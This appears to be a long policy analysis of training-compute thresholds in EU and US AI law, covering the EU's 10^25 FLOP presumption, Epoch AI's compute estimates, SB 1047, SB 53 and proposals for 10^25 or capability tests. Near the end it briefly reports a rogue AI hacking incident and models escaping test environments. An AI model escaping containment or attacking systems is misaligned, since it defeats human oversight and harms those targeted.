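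The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It applies the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the model's parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission considers that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

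*Article 52.6*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The 10^23 indicator and modified models

The Commission also had to decide which models count as general-purpose, because their providers have basic duties on documentation and copyright. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the threshold rose from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23 in the final version of July 2025. The model must also generate language, images or video, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains, so one trained with 10^24 FLOP only to forecast the weather would not qualify.

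The Commission was able to raise this number tenfold within months, to 10^23 FLOP, because it appears only in guidelines. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above the higher figure in May 2025, about ten times as many as were known to be above 10^25 FLOP.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the test, which is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute:

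C_modification > C_original / 3

This keeps ordinary fine-tuning out of scope, but the limit rises with the original model's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and would not normally become a provider. A developer that used the same amount to train a new model would exceed the threshold for systemic risk.

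The one-third rule can also miss important changes. About 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went to post-training, a quarter of the 80% that went to the base model. If another company had done the post-training, it would have stayed below the one-third mark, even though the result was a reasoning model that competed with o1.

### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's fullest count found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. The page is undated, but the count appears to be from around June 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a figure of "over 30" for that month, and the list includes Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but not GPT-5, released that August.

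CSIS gives a newer and lower figure. In May 2026, it found that Epoch was tracking about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP, three of them above 10^26. The number of models ever trained above a fixed threshold cannot fall, so the two counts must differ in what they include or in their estimates.

Both explanations seem to play a part. Ten of the 33 models in the earlier count are labeled "speculative", and eight of those have no numerical estimate. Epoch put one of the ten, Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it is not among the three models that CSIS names above 10^26. Conversely, the earlier list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, while CSIS places it above 10^26.

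The true number of models above the threshold by December 2026 is uncertain, but probably well above 33. Developers announced about two such models a month in 2024. At that rate, they would have added 36 in the 18 months after June 2025, for a total of roughly 70. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 had bounds ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, gives a range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

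A count also depends on how its author defines one model. Epoch does not count later versions built on the same training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would be a single entry. A regulator that counted each released version separately would get a higher number.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

Many developers do not publish their training compute. For some of these models, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores in three steps:

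1. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known compute, showing how scores rise as compute increases.
2. It reads the curve backwards to find how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question.
3. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median.

Epoch tested the method by hiding the true compute of models whose figures it knew. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven checks are shown here.

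| Model | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The other two checks also put the model on the correct side of the threshold. But the method failed on both models whose true compute was just below the threshold, where a regulator would most need it.

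The average error is a factor of 2.2, so a model estimated at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less may not have exceeded the 10^25 threshold. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25, so with an error of that size the true figure could be 7.3 × 10^24 or 3.5 × 10^25. Twelve of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are at or below 2.2 × 10^25, although several of those estimates are based on better evidence, such as published parameter counts.

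A developer's own disclosure sometimes leaves doubt about whether a model exceeds the threshold. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch instead lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2, which Inflection had reported training with that amount.

The method also overestimates a new model's compute if better training techniques give the model more capability per operation than the reference models get. Epoch tries to limit this error by using only fairly efficient models as references, and it does not apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also reflect inference compute.

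A regulator could still use benchmark scores to decide whom to question. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They would also treat a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's hardware-based and design-based compute totals as evidence of non-compliance. An error of 2.2 times is far too large for a regulator to prove that a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is wrong.

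### What the threshold catches and misses

As a fixed threshold ages, it still covers models that the frontier has moved past, and it misses newer models that reach the same capability with less compute.

GPT-4 is the clearest example of a model the threshold still catches, although by August 2026 the best model scored 36 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A developer that released a new model today with GPT-4's training compute and abilities would have to notify the Commission and either accept the stricter duties or try to rebut the presumption. Mistral Large, a French model from February 2024, is in a similar position. Epoch estimates its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its reported cost.

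DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite problem. DeepSeek built it on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If that was 80% of R1's total, the whole model took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 41% of the threshold. Epoch believes o1 took more than 10^25 FLOP, although it has no precise figure. The presumption therefore probably covers o1 but not R1, despite their similar abilities.

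OpenAI's smaller reasoning models may be another example. Epoch thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP, and o1-mini scored about ten index points above GPT-4. The compute that legally counts toward the threshold could be higher than Epoch's estimates if OpenAI used a bigger model to generate large amounts of private training data for them.

No change to the threshold would correct both errors. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude Mistral Large but leave R1 even further below it. Lowering it to 4 × 10^24 would include R1, but also many much weaker older models.

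### Three years without an update

Lawmakers expected the threshold to need changing. Algolia's *Article 52a*, a version of the text with older article numbers, already contains the threshold and a clause on updating it. In the final Act, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

The clause names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But better hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models.

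The Commission can make the change through a delegated act, a legal instrument that it adopts itself. The act enters into force unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. This is much quicker than amending the law through the ordinary procedure.

Pressure to use this power grew in 2025. On 30 July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired part of the work on the Code of Practice, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

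In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, announced six external studies on classifying models. One, by Erben and colleagues, recommends a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The studies do not represent the position of the Commission, which did not adopt the recommendation.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

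*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced the Commission's new enforcement powers in August 2026 but did not mention a new threshold or any designated model. It noted that the 60-member Scientific Panel had recently held its first meeting. The panel's alerts were therefore not a practical route to designation during most of the first year in which the duties applied.

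The European Commission reports that its AI Office had been receiving information from developers since 2025 and had held technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. But a search found no delegated act changing the threshold, no designation and no published list of models with systemic risk by 5 December 2026.

The wait for an update had reached 493 days, counted from the report of the French and German request. A delegated act adopted on 5 December could not have entered into force before March 2027. Slow legislatures cannot explain this delay, because the Commission already has the power to act. The Commission may have hesitated because the two kinds of error call for opposite changes, or because companies value a stable rule.

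### Raising the number, keeping it or designating models

Erben and colleagues make the most detailed case for raising the threshold. They want it to cover only the most advanced models, and object that 10^25 FLOP now includes earlier models that probably pose no systemic risk. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate in Epoch's 2025 list, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 were above 10^26 FLOP.

The argument for raising the threshold is partly about staff. Stan reported in July 2026 that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people, or about one for each of the 33 models. If GovAI's forecast for 2028 is right and the unit does not grow, there will be three to eight or nine models per person. Raising the threshold would let the unit examine fewer models more thoroughly, though the Commission could also hire more people.

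France and Germany have a different reason for wanting a higher threshold. Mistral is the only EU-based company on Epoch's list, and both of its models there would fall well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Relief for local firms is a legitimate political aim, but it is weaker support for a change under Article 51(3), which refers to the state of the art. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is a stronger legal argument for a higher threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones.

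Raising the threshold once would not suffice for long. In 2025, Epoch's median projection was that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues therefore propose regular updates, for example by setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch estimated that Grok-3, the largest model on its list, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so this rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Only six models with a numerical estimate exceeded that, and one of them was still in training.

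An automatic formula has drawbacks too. Developers could not be sure where the threshold would be when they finished a model, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with published forecasts of the threshold's likely range so that companies can plan.

The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that it is predictable and that wrongly including a model is easier to correct than wrongly missing one. A developer has a reason to contest the classification of an older or weaker model above the threshold, but no such incentive to report a dangerous model below it. The duties above the threshold can also be lighter for a model that resembles an existing safe one. According to CSIS, the Code of Practice lets companies skip an outside evaluation for such a model.

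This position has few outspoken defenders. The Commission has kept the number in practice but has not promised to keep it permanently, and Erben and colleagues concede that it may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broad range of models. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports keeping compute for now because, though imperfect, it is a better measure than the amount of training data. The submission also calls for an alternative based on capabilities, so it defends the use of compute more than this particular threshold.

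Others would rely more on designation. CSIS prefers designating individual models over writing rules for one technique, such as distillation, because developers may find other ways to build small but powerful models. Erben and colleagues would also use designation for models below the threshold. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower number would cover many old systems. A higher threshold for the largest models can be combined with designation for unusually capable smaller ones.

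That combination depends on the Commission actually designating models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. The internal note a year later listed the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had deprioritized, although it can still use the existing criteria. By 5 December 2026, 684 days after R1's release, no public designation of the model had turned up. The Commission may have examined R1 and concluded that it posed no systemic risk, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did so or never examined the model.

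## How the American 10^26 threshold aged

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, its threshold of 10^26 FLOP was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the largest model then known. State lawmakers have since copied the number into laws on frontier models. But developers have learned to build leading models with less compute, so some of the strongest models now fall below the threshold.

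### From the executive order to state law

The order defined "dual-use foundation models" in two ways. One definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters and dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. The interim definition for the reporting duty relied on training compute alone, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order did not explain the 10^26 figure, but a threshold above every existing model suits a duty to report plans for new ones.

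California's SB 1047 adopted the number in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this clause as an attempt to future-proof the bill. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a cautious estimate, the clause would after two years have reached models trained with

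10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to the threshold that Anthropic now proposes.

Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly replaced the clause's performance test with a cost test. The bill then covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The performance test would have extended the bill to cheap but capable models, whereas the cost test could only exclude models, and would have excluded more as computing became cheaper. At a mid-range estimate, training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost less than $100 million within three years, and the bill would no longer cover it.

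SB 1047 also covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. CSIS gives this compute threshold as 10^25, but the bill set it at 3 × 10^25. From 2027, a state agency could have reset both compute thresholds, but changing the cost thresholds would have required a new statute.

In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, Governor Newsom objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold as its only test for a model. It replaced the test of the model's cost with one of the developer's revenue.

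An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million, as well as distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks concern about DeepSeek-R1 probably prompted the distillation rule. Lawmakers removed that rule and adopted SB 53's tests, which a Massachusetts bill also uses.

| Text | Compute or performance test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
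| Executive Order 14110, interim definition | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | None |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | More than 10^26, or performance similar to such a model in 2024 | None |
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26, or fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 | Cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
| RAISE Act, earlier version | More than 10^26, or distillation | Cost of at least $100 million, or $5 million for distillation |
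| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |

#### Which operations count

The order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's text mentions only floating-point ones. The American wording stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. It also counts every operation equally, regardless of the numbers' precision. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach 10^26 for roughly half the money.

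The order did not specify which stages of training count toward the threshold. SB 53's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Successive updates can therefore push a later version of a model over the threshold even if the first version was below it.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data are private, but California's SB 53 does not mention it. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private data and 9 × 10^25 to train a model on them. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the Commission's method but 9 × 10^25 on a narrow reading of SB 53, in which case the California law does not apply to the model.

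### The first models above 10^26

According to Epoch AI, the first model above the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order about four weeks earlier, so no model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP came out during the 448 days it was in force.

The reporting duty still had some effect, because it applied to companies that were developing such a model or intended to, and xAI must have done much of the work on Grok-3 before the revocation. The order came about 16 months before Grok-3's release, which gives it a negative lag. SB 53 began to apply in January 2026, more than ten months after the release.

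OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month. Epoch's 2025 list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. CSIS, using Epoch's data from May 2026, puts it above 10^26, probably because Epoch revised its estimate in between.

Other evidence from Epoch AI conflicts on whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In September 2025, Epoch put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. At about $25 million for every 10^25 FLOP, $500 million buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a slightly cheaper model would be well above the threshold. But the same article uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and that would buy only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

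The two estimates are compatible if the older one was off by a factor of 2.2, the average error Epoch found when it tested its benchmark-based method. That would put the true figure as high as 1.4 × 10^26. OpenAI has not published a figure. The newer estimate deserves more weight, so GPT-4.5 was probably above 10^26, but a regulator could not have relied on either estimate. Grok-3 is the first model above the threshold whether or not GPT-4.5 exceeded it.

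### Epoch's forecast and the count in 2026

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. "Notable" models are those that are highly cited, widely used, very expensive, historically significant or the best of their time.

Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from spending on hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It then estimated how many models would pass a given threshold, using the number of notable models released each year and how far other models have historically fallen below the largest one.

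Two alternative scenarios show how much the result depends on these assumptions. In the conservative one, investment levels off after companies finish the data centres already under construction, and about 10 models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027. In the aggressive one, investment booms and spreads to more developers, and about 80 models exceed the threshold by then.

In the latest available count, from May 2026, CSIS identified three models above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That was less than a third of the number in either Epoch's median projection for the start of 2026 or its conservative scenario for the start of 2027.

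Part of the shortfall arises because Epoch can only count models whose compute someone can estimate. More models have also come out since May. The true total may have reached the conservative scenario's 10 by now, but the median of 30 looks unlikely, because developers found cheaper ways to improve their models than further enlarging the final training run.

### GPT-5 and GPT-6

The best example is GPT-5, for which Epoch's median estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American threshold and probably less than GPT-4.5 used. Each earlier whole-number GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

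One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for answering users.

OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore applied reasoning training to a smaller model. According to Epoch AI, a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more high-quality training problems than the company had time to prepare.

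OpenAI's total research effort grew even as the compute used in its final training run, the figure that matters legally, fell. Epoch cites estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

GPT-5 was also better at tasks such as coding and search, so a regulator that used 10^26 FLOP to choose between the two models would probably have examined only the weaker one.

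Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 seems to have held. Developers had been increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, too fast for it to remain a small part of the total for long.

OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure for GPT-6 Astra, but it trained the model on more than 100,000 chips. You puts Nvidia's H100 chip at about three times the performance of the A100, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If 100,000 H100s ran at 30% of their rated speed, the time to reach the American threshold would be

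10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 seconds

or about 39 days. Newer chips would take less time, and large training runs often last for months, so GPT-6 Astra is very probably above 10^26. Even so, the largest runs have not returned to the old pace. You expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In a post on X on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the strongest evidence that the threshold has aged. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that some of the models used considerably less and that McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute.

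The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. SB 53 counts both pre-training and post-training, so a figure for pre-training alone would have been of little use in applying it.

McCandlish did not list the models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, guessed that several versions of Claude Opus were below 10^26 and that Mythos and Fable were above it. He had previously guessed that the early Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26. If his newer guess is right, the two families at the centre of the American government's response in 2026 exceed the threshold, and the models it misses are Anthropic's less powerful ones.

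Nobody outside Anthropic can check the statement, and a reputation for efficient training is commercially useful. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors, and he used it to argue for rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. The statement also fits Epoch's independent estimate for GPT-5.

McCandlish argued that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so training compute is a poorer guide to how fast frontier models are improving than many people assume. He also argued that as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, capabilities could improve even faster without much larger training runs. He concluded that regulators should look beyond the size of a single run and consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

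#### Which models SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If its annual revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. But the framework and the transparency reports that accompany new releases have to cover only the company's frontier models.

| Company | Annual revenue | Model | Main duties for that model |
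|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports |
| A | $10 billion | 8 × 10^25 FLOP, newer and more capable | None |
| B | $10 billion | 9 × 10^25 FLOP, its largest | None |
| C | $100 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic transparency report, incident reports |

If Nesov's guess is right, Anthropic is like company A, and the law covers it as a developer but does not cover most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If none of its models exceeded 10^26, Anthropic would be like company B, and the main duties would not apply to it.

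CSIS concluded that SB 53's tests would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, because they had developed the three models known to exceed the threshold. That conclusion probably understates the law's reach, because CSIS treated models with no published or estimated compute as below the threshold. Developers know their own totals, but SB 53 does not require them to publish the figures. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP.

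Little may change for users in the short term. The large developers published safety documents before SB 53 required them, and Anthropic can keep publishing them for models below 10^26. But the law would not require a company to do so.

McCandlish also argued that reliance on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Lowering the number might not have changed this. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Even for a model above 10^26, the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

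Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that the state should have kept his original. But the final version of SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, plus a cost test, so it would also have missed the attack if the models involved were below 10^26.

### A threshold of 10^25 for large developers

Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that meet two conditions:

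- they develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator.

By CSIS's count, the lower threshold would raise the number of known models in scope from three to about eighteen, before the money tests removed any. It would also leave more room for efficiency improvements, based on Nesov's guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. A developer could then match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP, right at the American threshold, and the next improvement would take such a model below it. Reducing the compute from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would take just over two more threefold cuts.

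The main weakness of a 10^25 threshold is already visible in Europe, where it covers models far behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, the figure that Anthropic wants the United States to abandon. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's financial tests would exempt small companies, including those with old models just above 10^25, while the EU's presumption applies to developers of any size. But Anthropic's proposal would still cover a large company's GPT-4-class model, and reviewing it would take up evaluators' time.

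California may adopt the lower threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026 (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026), 434 days after Newsom signed SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises the bill as SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25, evaluators embedded in the companies and stronger enforcement.

#### Does the proposal favour incumbents?

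When a large company asks for regulation, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. Mowshowitz expects this charge against AB 1, and it applies at least as well to a proposal that a leading developer wrote. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results. A legal duty to do so would cost it little, while a competitor without a safety team would have to build one.

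Mowshowitz replies that the rules restrict only the leading developers, so they put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Under Anthropic's proposal, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties.

McCandlish says that Anthropic cannot see other companies' figures but believes it trains more efficiently, so a lower threshold might cover more of its models than of theirs. If he is right, the present threshold favours Anthropic, because a less efficient competitor needs more than 10^26 FLOP to match a model that Anthropic can train with less, and SB 53 covers only the competitor's model. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would remove that advantage.

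Anthropic's position on federal law also counts against the charge. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reports that the company asked Congress not to override state rules unless it passed a rigorous federal law. A company that mainly wanted lighter regulation would have had good reason to support President Trump's plan to supersede state rules with a federal law.

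None of these replies helps a mid-sized company about to cross the revenue line. A hypothetical fixed compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.1% from one earning $20 billion. The charge is therefore weak as applied to start-ups but more serious for the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Duties that increase gradually with size would reduce the problem.

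### Revenue and spending tests

Revenue is easy to audit and does not depend on how a company trains its models, so a revenue test does not weaken as training becomes more efficient. However, it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance rather than the danger of its models. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had nothing to sell would escape SB 53's main duties, however capable its model was. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover that laboratory.

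SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, so a carmaker that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would face the full duties even if it earned nothing from AI. Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI, so the same carmaker would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, bases its threshold on spending alone. It would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, which reportedly cost only about $6 million to train but came after hundreds of experiments.

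An annual spending total has the advantage of including experiments, which a threshold for the final training run leaves out. GPT-5 might have fallen below 10^26, but OpenAI's multibillion-dollar research budget would have put the company far above any of these spending thresholds. However, fixed dollar thresholds also become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, $5 million buys a more capable model every year, so a developer could eventually build a dangerous one for less than that.

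### Capability tests

A law could also cover models based on what they can do. This would solve the efficiency problem directly, because a model with a dangerous ability would be covered however little compute it took to train. Anthropic's framework leaves this for later, saying such a threshold may make sense as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

Drafting the test is harder. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes tests that name specific measures, such as a score on a given benchmark, from tests that describe dangerous abilities in general terms. Specific measures are easier to apply but go out of date, so they suit agency rules that officials can revise. A general description lasts longer but leaves developers unsure whether it covers them.

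Test results also come too late to trigger duties during training. SB 1047's abandoned clause avoided this problem because it was based on the performance a developer could reasonably expect. Developers would have to test even the models they believe are harmless, since otherwise a company could stay out of scope by not testing.

Pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls between compute and a capability test. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n tokens that actually came next, then

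loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. If a better algorithm raised that probability to 1/6 with the same training compute, the loss would fall to about 1.8. A limit based on loss would therefore reflect efficiency gains in pre-training that a FLOP threshold misses.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a set milestone. He proposed this as voluntary restraint, but lawmakers could use the same measure in a statute. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and supported the search for shared measures. But he pointed out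 that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would have missed much of what made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text to make their results comparable.

None of these measures is sufficient alone, which is an argument for adding a capability test to a compute threshold, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did.

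### Who updates the number

Any fixed number will need revising, and the American texts assign that task to different bodies. Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute figures. SB 53 only requires the state to review its definitions every year and recommend changes, so the legislature has to pass a new law to change 10^26. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a larger role, which lawmakers removed.

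Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that American courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes as they once did, so a company could more easily challenge a new threshold unless the statute clearly authorised it.

The power to update a threshold also has no effect unless someone uses it. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law but had not done so by December 2026. California can change its threshold only by passing a new law, yet a bill to do so appeared within a year of SB 53 taking effect.

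The political setting helps explain the difference. California had just reviewed its AI safety law after a series of incidents in which models escaped test environments. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include mandatory standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and powers to shut down dangerous models and to limit AI that designs its own successors. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi (2026) had said that the choice of which companies to cover would shape California's approach for years. The first annual review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027, 25 days after Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill.
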